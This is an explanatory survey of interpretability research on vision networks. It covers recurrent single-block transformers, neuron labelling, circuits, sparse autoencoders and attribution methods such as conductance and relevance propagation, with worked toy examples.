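Some of this apparent self-correction could come from the growing length of the states. Suppose a disturbance changes (4, 0) to (4, 1), which turns it by 14 degrees. If the later blocks add (36, 0) in both cases, the final states are (40, 0) and (40, 1), only 1.4 degrees apart, although no block has corrected anything. Adding the updates from the undisturbed run to the disturbed state shows how much the angle would narrow without correction. Only narrowing beyond that amount in the actual disturbed run would be evidence of correction. A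 random disturbance is also unlikely to push the state of a husky image towards those of malamutes, so recovery from one is weak evidence of how firmly the category is fixed.

Jacobs and colleagues measured the angle by which each token turned from one block to the next. The register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch, turned little, and the image tokens turned somewhat more. The class token turned sharply near the end and reached its final direction only in the last phase. Disturbing it late also had more effect on its final direction. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a class token may align with its class vector only in the final blocks, and they fit poorly with the idea that every block makes a similar small improvement to one estimate.

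The updates became simpler, varying in only about six directions in the last phase. The image tokens also increasingly moved together, so tokens that started as different patches of a photograph received similar changes by the end. The speed of turning changed abruptly at the phase boundaries, which suggests that the boundaries mark a change in what the blocks do as well as in how similar their outputs are.

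### One block trained from scratch

Raptor imitates a network that already had separate blocks. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) instead used ImageNet labels to train a classifier that had only one block from the start. The small and base versions apply this block 12 times, and the large version applies it 24 times. Bulat and colleagues trained similar single-block networks with a different recipe. The table pairs each single-block network with a standard one of the same width and number of steps.

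| Size | Byra: one block | Byra: separate blocks | Bulat: one block | Bulat: separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 68.1% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 79.9% |
| Base | 77.9% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| Large | 80.5% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 84.1% |

At base size, Byra and colleagues lost only one percentage point of accuracy by reusing a block, while cutting the number of parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million. Bulat and colleagues lost 6.4 points, mostly because their standard network was almost four points better than Byra's. Their single-block network was only slightly worse. Byra's loss may be small because the training recipe didn't make full use of separate blocks. Bulat and colleagues closed their gap by storing four feed-forward layers and mixing them by depth, which brought the base model to 83.0%.

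Both groups found a large gap at small size. Byra and colleagues found that widening the state helped a lot, but increasing the steps from 12 to 18 or the attention heads from 6 to 48 did not help much. They also kept the small width and twelve steps but divided the steps among more blocks. Two blocks reached 72.9%, four reached 76.4%, and six blocks used twice each reached 78.1%, almost the same as twelve separate blocks. A wide state may have more room for the signals that make the same weights act differently at different steps, though the experiments don't test this.

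### The same weights at different stages

A fixed rule can perform different stages of a computation because its input changes. Suppose a state has two numbers, both starting at 0. Each step halves the first number's distance from 1. It also adds to the second number any amount by which the first exceeded 0.5 at the start of the step.

| Step | Added to the first number | Added to the second number | State afterwards |
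|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | (0.75, 0) |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | (0.875, 0.25) |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | (0.9375, 0.625) |

Suppose the first number measured how well the network had located a husky and the second was its husky score. The first two steps would then only locate the dog, and the later ones would mostly classify it, even though every step follows the same rule.

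Something like this seems to happen in Byra's base-size network. To measure classification, Byra and colleagues stopped the network after each step and applied its classifier. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose sharply after about step six, and kept improving until the end. To measure localisation, they used photographs with outlined objects and checked whether the class token's strongest attention fell inside the outline. The best attention head located objects most accurately around the middle steps and then got worse, even as classification improved. The average over all heads followed a similar but weaker trend.

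The network appears to locate the object before it determines the category. When it determines the category is less certain, because the classifier was trained only on the state after step twelve and may miss the class in earlier states. By the later steps, background tokens may also carry evidence for the class, as Vilas and colleagues found in standard models, so the decline in localisation doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost the object's location.

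Individual neurons also responded to different patterns at different steps. Byra and colleagues generated images that strongly activated chosen neurons at the output of the feed-forward layer. For the three neurons they show, the images had simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones. Every step uses the same weights, so this progression can't be attributed to different weights in different blocks, as it might be in a standard network. Three examples are too few to establish how common the change is.

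An intervention gives stronger evidence. Byra and colleagues split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple components:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ

Component i measures how far the input points along v_i, multiplies the result by σ_i, and outputs it along u_i. For each step, the researchers estimated how much the loss would change if they weakened each component. They then removed 60% of the components from the attention layer's value matrix, which determines what information tokens pass to one another. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose which components to remove separately for each step, but about 23% when they removed the same ones at every step.

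Choosing components separately for each step gives more freedom, which might explain the advantage. To rule this out, Byra and colleagues kept the twelve selections but assigned them to the wrong steps, and accuracy was again lower than with the correct order. Different steps therefore rely on different parts of the same matrix. They also share many components, since far more were important at nine or more of the twelve steps than random selection would produce.

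Adding a learned signal to mark each step raised the network's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, so the state itself must carry enough information to make the block act differently early and late. This also limits what Raptor's results can prove about DINOv2. One repeated block can replace DINOv2's first seven, but it may still do something different to a photograph of a husky each time it is applied.

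## Which simpler features is a category built from?

Byra and colleagues described the neurons they studied by generating images that strongly activated them. Other researchers have used such descriptions to find out whether ordinary networks build a category like "car" from simpler features such as wheels and windows.

### Three ways to describe a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. However, these photographs usually have many things in common. If a neuron's top ten photographs all show huskies in snow, it might respond to pointed ears, grey fur or the snow.

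A second method synthesises an image. Starting from random noise, a researcher calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the neuron's activation a, then moves all the pixels x slightly in the direction that increases it:

x_new = x + η·∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size, and the researcher repeats the step many times. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that this separates features that activate the neuron from features that only occur alongside them. Snow would appear in the image only if it raised the activation.

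Without further constraints, though, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that don't occur in photographs. To avoid this, researchers penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that the patterns that remain don't depend on an exact position, angle or size.

A single synthesised image can also give too narrow a description of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

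The third method, Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons automatically. It uses photographs in which people have outlined concepts such as wheels or grass. For each neuron, it marks the areas with very high activation and compares them with the outlines of every concept:

score = area in both / area in either

If the marked areas cover 100 pixels, the wheels cover 80, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score for "wheel" is 60/120 = 0.5. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

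The main weakness is that the label must come from a fixed list. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They seem to help find the boundary of an object against a blurred background. A list of everyday concepts has no entry for this pattern, so such a neuron would get a misleading label or none.

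### Testing what the images suggest

Synthesised images can be misleading. In 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added circuits to networks so that the synthesis produced arbitrary pictures, while the networks still behaved normally on photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process synthesised images very differently from photographs. According to the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers also adjust their methods by looking at the results instead of fixing a procedure in advance, so they may end up with the methods whose images look most meaningful to people.

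The best reply is to test a neuron's description without relying on synthesised images. Olah and colleagues did this for a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. When they drew artificial curves, each neuron responded only to those near its expected angle, and it did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the next neuron in the family became active.

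The weights gave further evidence. Each curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors along the shape of the curve, and later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues set the weights of some neurons by hand, following their account of how the detectors work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of angles and radii.

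These results would be hard to explain if the synthesised images of curves were misleading, though the tests can't rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons. Curves are easy to draw at every angle and size, but testing a dog-head detector this way takes much more work, so most descriptions of neurons in later layers are supported by less evidence.

### A car detector and its parts

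Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

One neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. It receives input from the previous layer's detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. The table reduces this arrangement to three rows, with invented numbers.

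| Earlier detector | Weight at the top | Weight in the middle | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 0 | +2 |

A car with windows at the top, its body in the middle and wheels at the bottom scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The same car upside down scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the network sets to zero. The neuron therefore responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence.

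The weights show which earlier neurons the car detector uses and where, so they are more direct evidence for building from parts than a list of what each layer detects. But the names of the earlier neurons still come from the methods above, and each neuron also has many small weights that nobody has explained. Connections in InceptionV1 also often pass through a narrower intermediate step, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together, which ignores a non-linear function between them.

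InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads responds to how parts such as eyes, fur and snout are arranged, as well as to whether they are present. Over three layers, it has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. Some neurons respond to a head and neck only when the head is on the correct side.

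In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than building a better car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons.

Suppose one neuron responds to long-snouted dogs and another to flat-faced dogs, and the network represents a car by activating both. The activations are (1, 0) for a long-snouted dog, (0, 1) for a flat-faced dog and (1, 1) for a car. A later neuron can detect the car by adding the two numbers, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. This gives 1 for the car and 0 for either dog, so two neurons are enough for three features. But a photograph with both kinds of dog also gives (1, 1), so the later neuron would respond as it does to a car. Sharing neurons therefore works best for things that rarely appear together, which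 Olah and colleagues say is true of cars and dogs.

Superposition makes circuits much harder to follow. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

ImageNet's thousand classes also don't include "car", only narrower types such as convertible and minivan. The circuit explains how the network detects a car, but not how it chooses between these classes. Researchers use other tools, such as graphs built from transcoders, to trace a particular photograph's class score back through such features.

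### Colours, textures and objects across layers

Google Research's announcement of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* describes the order of features in GoogLeNet as edges, textures, patterns, parts and then objects. A convolutional network almost has to start with small patterns because each early neuron receives input from only a small area of the image. A vision transformer doesn't have this limit because attention connects every part of the image from the first block.

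Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested whether transformers nevertheless follow a similar order. They compared four models with 12 blocks and 768 output neurons per block:

- a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k labels
- DINOv2
- CLIP
- MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images.

They labelled the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlines. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images. For each neuron, it then finds the word that best fits the images with the highest activations, with a penalty for words that fit many images anyway:

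score(word) = log(fit to the neuron's top images) − λ·log(fit to images in general)

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose score was above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 per block. Across all the models, these neurons had 1,450 different labels, which the researchers sorted into nine categories with the help of two chatbots. The table leaves out three minor categories.

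| Category | Number of words | Where it was most common in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | the first block, with almost none in the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | early and middle blocks |
| Objects and machines | 449 | late blocks |
| Natural elements and organisms, including animals | 254 | late blocks |
| Places and buildings | 270 | mostly steady, with a peak in the middle of DINOv2 |
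| Activities | 154 | mostly steady, but about 25% of neurons late in CLIP |

The early blocks had fewer than 100 different labels each, and the late blocks had about twice as many. In the first block of the ViT trained on labels, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most labels in later blocks belonged to only one or two neurons. Almost half the labelled neurons in the middle blocks of MAE had labels for textures and materials. ResNet-50 followed the same general order as the transformers, with more texture neurons in its middle layers.

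These results support an order from colours and textures to objects, but they don't test the step from parts to objects. None of the nine categories is for edges or parts, so a neuron labelled "wheel" would presumably count as an object. Keeping only the neurons above each layer's average also gives every block a similar number of labelled neurons, which hides any difference between blocks in how many neurons have a clear meaning.

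The labels depend on the vocabulary and on what CLIP recognises. In a user study by Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect, about 55% to 80% of the descriptions fitted the neurons, and 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple description. Dorszewski and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold with other words and categories, but they didn't repeat the analysis with a different list.

They also measured complexity without using words. They used a separate network, trained on human ratings of 9,600 images, to estimate the visual complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, fell a little and rose again in the last layer. So the move from simple to complex images can't be due only to the word list.

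The categories a network has to distinguish also affect its features. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to recognise 200 species of bird or eight types of blood cell. Neurons in the late blocks then had fewer distinct labels. Colour neurons became more common for both tasks, and texture neurons became more common for blood cells. Labels for animals and other natural things became only slightly more common after training on birds, perhaps because species differ mainly in details such as plumage colour.

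### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Labelling a neuron with one word works poorly if the neuron responds to both cats and cars. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It takes a layer's activations x and computes a longer list of features z, most of them zero, from which it then reconstructs x:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

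L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the features. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. These columns need a fixed length, or the autoencoder could reduce the second penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns.

The two neurons for dogs and cars show why the penalty helps. The autoencoder can reconstruct the car's activations (1, 1) by adding the two dog directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If it also has a direction (0.71, 0.71), it can use that one alone with a strength of 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a separate car feature. The penalty can't resolve every ambiguity, since a photograph with both kinds of dog has the same activations and would also activate the car feature.

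Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. To find features for whole branches of the ImageNet hierarchy, they listed the classes that activated each feature and found the smallest branch containing all of them. They then calculated

coverage = classes that activate the feature / classes in that branch

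A single stray class can greatly reduce a feature's coverage. A feature that responds to both of ImageNet's whale classes, grey whale and killer whale, has a coverage of 2/2 = 1. If it also responded to one class of ship, the smallest branch containing all three would include most of the thousand classes, and coverage would fall below 0.01.

| What they examined | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
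|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

Layer 36 of DINOv2 had 90 features that each responded to every class in a branch of the class hierarchy containing two or more classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships. Sparse features match the hierarchy far more often than neurons or random directions do, although only about 0.1% of them match it well. DINOv2 could not have learned these groups from ImageNet labels, because it was trained without them.

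The autoencoders detected little activity in early layers. This is probably due more to the class token, which starts out identical for every photograph, than to the network as a whole. Features for colours and textures could already be present in the image tokens.

Features for broad groups are also rare in a small classifier trained on ImageNet labels. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at many points during the training of a 12-block vision transformer. After the first pass through the data, 70 of the 825 active features in a sample of layers responded mainly to one class, and none responded mainly to a small group of related classes. After 300 passes, 461 of 1,406 active features responded mainly to one class and 42 to a small group. They counted a group only if it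 had at most ten classes with the same immediate parent in WordNet, so a feature for all 120 dog breeds would not have counted.

The layer in which a feature was easiest to detect also changed during training for many features, mostly to an earlier layer. The depth where a feature appears can therefore depend on how long the network has trained.

### Edits that change the predicted class

A feature that responds to churches may still have no effect on whether the network predicts "church". To test this, Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final averaged vector of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes, then used the features to edit the output matrix. To suppress a feature, he multiplied each weight by a factor that depends on how much the feature contributes to that number in the vector:

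w_new = w·max(0, 1 − α·|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution, taken from W_dec, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the final vector is (3, 2), the weights for church are (2, 0) and the weights for golf ball are (0, 1). Church scores 6 and golf ball scores 2. If the church feature contributes 0.9 to the first number and 0.1 to the second, an edit with α = 1 multiplies each class's first weight by 0.1 and its second by 0.9. Church then scores 0.6 and golf ball scores 1.8, so the prediction changes from church to golf ball.

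The same thing happened with a real photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball. The original network predicted "church", but suppressing the main church feature changed the prediction to "golf ball", as did strengthening the golf ball feature. On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Flovik got similar results with ViT-B/16, and somewhat larger side effects on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

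These edits show that the output depends on the numbers each feature writes to, but they show little about how a church differs from its simpler parts. The features come from the last vector, and Flovik chose each one because it was most active for a particular class, so suppressing one is close to removing that class from the output matrix.

Editing a feature shared by two classes is more informative. One feature responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps, while suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. So a part that clearly belongs to a category may matter little to the network's decision if other parts provide the same evidence.

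Editing features in an image encoder can also change how a model describes an image in words. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. When they removed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit. They caution that removing one feature may not be enough, because related features can represent the same concept. This case study used a single image and shows only that the features can affect a later description.

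### Whole digits or pen strokes

Different designs of sparse autoencoder can split the same images into different features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs trained on images of handwritten digits. The design with the loss given above learned features that looked like whole digits. Three others, which limit the number of active features in different ways, learned features that looked like pen strokes.

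The fifth design chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Its most frequently used features were pen strokes, but those with the highest average activation were whole digits. Depending on which list they inspected, someone might conclude that the autoencoder builds digits from strokes or that it stores them whole. Because these autoencoders learned directly from images, the differences can't come from a classifier's layers.

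Järve and colleagues found that features in deeper layers responded to a wider mix of classes than those in earlier layers when the network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, but the pattern reversed when it trained on ten broad classes. They suggest this could be because their autoencoders had only 960 features, too few for one per ImageNet class. The apparent change with depth may therefore partly reflect the autoencoder's size. They also warn that features can differ between training runs, so a feature found in one run needs confirmation in others.

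Even features that look meaningful might reveal little about what a network has learned. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that some standard interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Such scores therefore can't show that a feature is part of a learned computation.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer a stricter test for images. They first match features to human labels such as "striped belly", allowing several features per label because an autoencoder may separate stripes from bellies. They then use an image generator to change one property of a photograph, such as a bird's belly pattern, and check whether the matched features respond:

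score = change in features for the added property − change in features for the removed property

Suppose they change 100 birds from solid to striped bellies. If the share with an active "striped" feature rises from 20% to 80%, and the share with an active "solid" feature falls from 90% to 40%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. A feature that only responds to a typical background would not change, as with the matched images from the driving simulator.

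This score was close to zero for autoencoders with random weights and clearly higher for trained ones. Matching features to labels also distinguished the two. Three established measures were less reliable, and one rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. However, Klotz and colleagues randomised only the autoencoder or its features, not the underlying image model. A full answer to the objection would also require training autoencoders on an untrained image model and applying the same test.

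They also found that larger dictionaries matched the labels for birds better, up to 2,048 features, in a common design that keeps only the 32 most active features per image. But the features' responses to edited photographs were best at much smaller dictionary sizes and then deteriorated sharply. Some of the extra matches were apparently coincidences or relied on something that usually accompanies the labelled property. A linear probe still predicted the labels considerably better than the matched features did, so the autoencoders recovered only part of what could be decoded from the activations.

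## How can one image's class score be traced back through the layers?

Attribution methods try to explain why a network gave one particular photograph its label. Knowing that the network has features for steeples or striped bellies isn't enough to explain this, so the methods divide the photograph's class score among its pixels, or among the units (neurons and channels) between the pixels and the output.

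A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose it receives two numbers, x for pointed ears and y for grey fur, and a photograph of a husky has x = 2 and y = 1. Two hidden units add up to the husky logit:

A = ReLU(x + y) = 3

B = ReLU(x − y) = 1

husky logit = A + B = 4

### Activation times gradient

The simplest score multiplies a unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the logit rises as the unit's activation rises:

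score of A = A·∂(logit)/∂A

The gradient is 1 for both units, so A scores 3 and B scores 1. Each score is exactly how much the logit falls when that unit is set to zero, from 4 to 1 for A and from 4 to 3 for B.

The score and the loss agree if the logit changes at a constant rate as the unit goes from its actual value to zero. In ResNet-50, this is true of the 2,048 averaged channels, because the output matrix only multiplies and adds. Units in earlier layers affect the logit through later ReLUs, so the rate can change as the unit goes to zero.

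Adding a final step to the small network shows what can go wrong. The step could be a cap, which reduces any value above 2 to 2, or a threshold, which subtracts 3 and sets negative results to zero.

| Final step | Score | A × gradient | Loss when A is set to zero | Conductance of A | Conductance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold of 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

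With the cap, activation times gradient gives A no credit, because a slightly smaller A would leave the score at 2. With the threshold, it gives A a credit of 3, although the score is only 1. Removing one unit at a time is also an imperfect standard. With the cap, removing B alone doesn't change the score and removing A alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 2.

### Layer conductance

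Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe both faults and propose the measure in the last two columns, called conductance. It follows the network from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real photograph in many small steps. At each step, a researcher multiplies the change in the unit by the current gradient, then adds up the products. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, and F is the class score, then

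conductance of A = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂A)·(dA/dα) dα

In the small network with a baseline of x = y = 0, A grows as 3α and B as α. Their sum reaches the cap of 2 at α = 0.5, where the gradient drops from 1 to 0. A's conductance is therefore 1.5 and B's is 0.5, the amounts they have grown by that point. In any one layer, the conductances add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

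Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over all the input pixels, which was slow to compute. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance equals integrated gradients, an existing method for pixels, applied to the hidden layer. Standard software can compute this version efficiently.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

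Conductance divides the score within one layer, but it doesn't show how the credit of a late unit depends on earlier ones. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that passes the score backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit j hands its relevance R_j to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

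R_i = Σⱼ (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions to j. The shares z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation rule.

In the small network, A receives a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 1. A's input was 2 from the ears and 1 from the fur, while B's input was 2 from the ears and −1 from the fur.

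| Relevance passed back | To ears (x) | To fur (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Through B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Through both | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In larger networks, large positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which leaves z_j close to zero and makes the shares very large. A common remedy is to add a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a classifier of tissue images whose output layer uses this rule with ε = 1. With that value, A would pass back 1.5 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 1, so the conservation rule would no longer hold exactly.

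### Following one hidden feature

The bottom row of the table gives fur no relevance because fur raises A and lowers B by the same amount. This is correct for the overall effect, but it hides the fact that both units respond to fur. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues keep the rows separate. At a chosen layer, they let relevance through one channel and set it to zero in all the others. Repeating this for each channel produces separate heatmaps that add up to the ordinary one.

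Researchers can also stop the trace at an earlier layer to see which simpler features a channel's relevance came from. In VGG-16, one late channel responded to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater, much of that channel's relevance came from earlier channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures and colourful feathers. The researchers named these channels by looking at example images, so the names are less certain than the flow of relevance between the channels.

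Relevance can also separate channels that look nearly interchangeable when judged only by what activates them. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in another VGG-16 that all responded to buttons or keys. Two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while the reverse was true of a channel for keyboard layouts.

For one photograph of a safe, the most relevant pixels formed a band across the middle, over a watermark. Several channels that detect white strokes had responded to its lettering. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and found that the watermark helped the prediction but wasn't decisive. One of the channels also contributed to other classes with watermarked photographs, such as "whistle" and "can opener". But it also helped the network recognise pumas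 by their whiskers, so deleting it might do harm.

The researchers trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Volunteers then used explanations to judge whether the border had affected the prediction. With the channel-by-channel explanations, they were right in 89.1% of cases where it had and 72.6% of cases where it had not. With integrated gradients, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance, yet those volunteers were the most confident in their answers.

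### Searching for the few units that matter

Scores for individual units can be used to search for the few that one image's prediction depends on, which is sometimes called activation tracing. One approach is to remove the highest-scoring units until the prediction changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs, ranking 5,484 channels by conductance. They had to remove an average of 3.7 channels to change the prediction. Only three photographs required removing more than ten, and none required more than 16. When they instead ranked the channels by a measure that adds up the gradients but ignores how the unit itself changes, removing the top ten changed only five of the 100 predictions.

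A changed prediction is fairly weak evidence, since the network may only have switched from husky to malamute, a similar breed. Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed one channel at a time and compared the drop in the logit with each method's score for that channel. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient, and only 0.07 for activation alone. They point out that this test favours activation times gradient, because removing one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient. Conductance did better when they used the scores to choose channels for new five-class classifiers. Over four such tasks, classifiers with five channels reached an average accuracy of 68.9% with conductance and 56.9% with activation times gradient.

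The opposite approach is to look for the smallest set of units that reproduces the output when all the others are zero. This sounds like a stricter test, but it can pick units that had nothing to do with the original prediction. Suppose the small network has another unit in a later layer, which also adds to the logit:

D = ReLU(4 − 2A)

husky logit = A + B + D

For the husky, A is 3, so D is 0 and the logit is still 4. If a search removes A and B, D rises to 4 and the logit is again 4. D alone is therefore the smallest path that reproduces the output, even though it was inactive for this photograph. With A removed, D would also produce a logit of 4 for a teapot.

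Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this happens in a real network. They searched for paths in VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping 10% of the neurons. In one search, designed to find irrelevant paths, about 69% of the neurons in the resulting paths had been inactive in the original network. This figure shows how badly the approach can fail and is not a typical result. With distillation guided routing, a published method, about 8% of the neurons had been inactive, and the paths were further from the originally active neurons when the search started from random values.

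They instead rank neurons by contribution and keep the highest. They estimate this contribution with activation times gradient, or with integrated gradients from a baseline where activations are zero. Zero is a more natural baseline for a neuron than for a pixel, because an inactive neuron usually means its feature is absent, while a black pixel may belong to a black dog. Both methods give an inactive neuron a score of exactly zero, so D could never enter the path.

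That rule guarantees that the paths exclude inactive neurons, so this exclusion isn't evidence for the paths. Better evidence comes from images that the researchers generated to activate the network through the selected path alone. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based paths produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruned paths produced something like noise. Still, a high contribution in the full network doesn't mean that the path can work alone. When Khakzar and colleagues used a path to trace the pixels, they kept every other neuron at its original value instead of removing it.

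### Graphs built from transcoders

The methods so far divide credit among the network's own units, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces a transformer's feed-forward layer with a sparse model whose features may be easier to name. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input rather than to reconstruct the input.

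Even with transcoders in place, attention and normalisation respond to the image in non-linear ways. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, explain the usual solution. They run the model on one input, record the attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. Between any two features, the model then only multiplies and adds. The connection from an earlier feature s to a later feature t has the weight

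A_s→t = a_s·∂a_t/∂a_s

where a_s and a_t are their activations. This is activation times gradient again, with a later feature in place of the class score. Since everything in between is now linear, the incoming connections add up to a feature's input before its own non-linear step. Yang and colleagues include the transcoder's error as a separate item in the graph, so the sum also accounts for what the transcoder missed.

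Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that a token on the husky's ears sent information to the class token, but not why the class token attended to the ears. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a limitation of its software for language models. It also notes that similar features tend to recur in several layers, which makes graphs large and repetitive. The software trains transcoders whose features can write to several later layers at once, so one feature can replace many copies.

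Once the graph is complete, a researcher can divide the credit for the logit backwards through it. If features A and B have connections of 3 and 1 into the husky logit, their shares are 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25. Each feature's share is then divided among its own inputs. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method called MassFlow, which ignores negative connections. A passes 0.50 to the ears and 0.25 to the fur. B passes all of its 0.25 to the ears because its connection from the fur is negative. The ears get 0.75 in total and the fur gets 0.25, whereas relevance propagation gave them 4 and 0. A high MassFlow therefore shows that a feature supported the prediction along some route, but not that its overall effect was positive.

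### From fire to "angry"

Ding and colleagues used these graphs to study how vision transformers recognise abstract ideas such as anger, which an icon can suggest with flames or a frowning face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words and divided them into icons without the written word, icons that show mostly the word, and mixtures of word and picture. In each group, they traced ten icons for each of 100 words through CLIP and DINOv2, using transcoders trained on ImageNet photographs. CLIP compares an image with the text of each candidate word, and its top choice was right for 74.3% of the icons.

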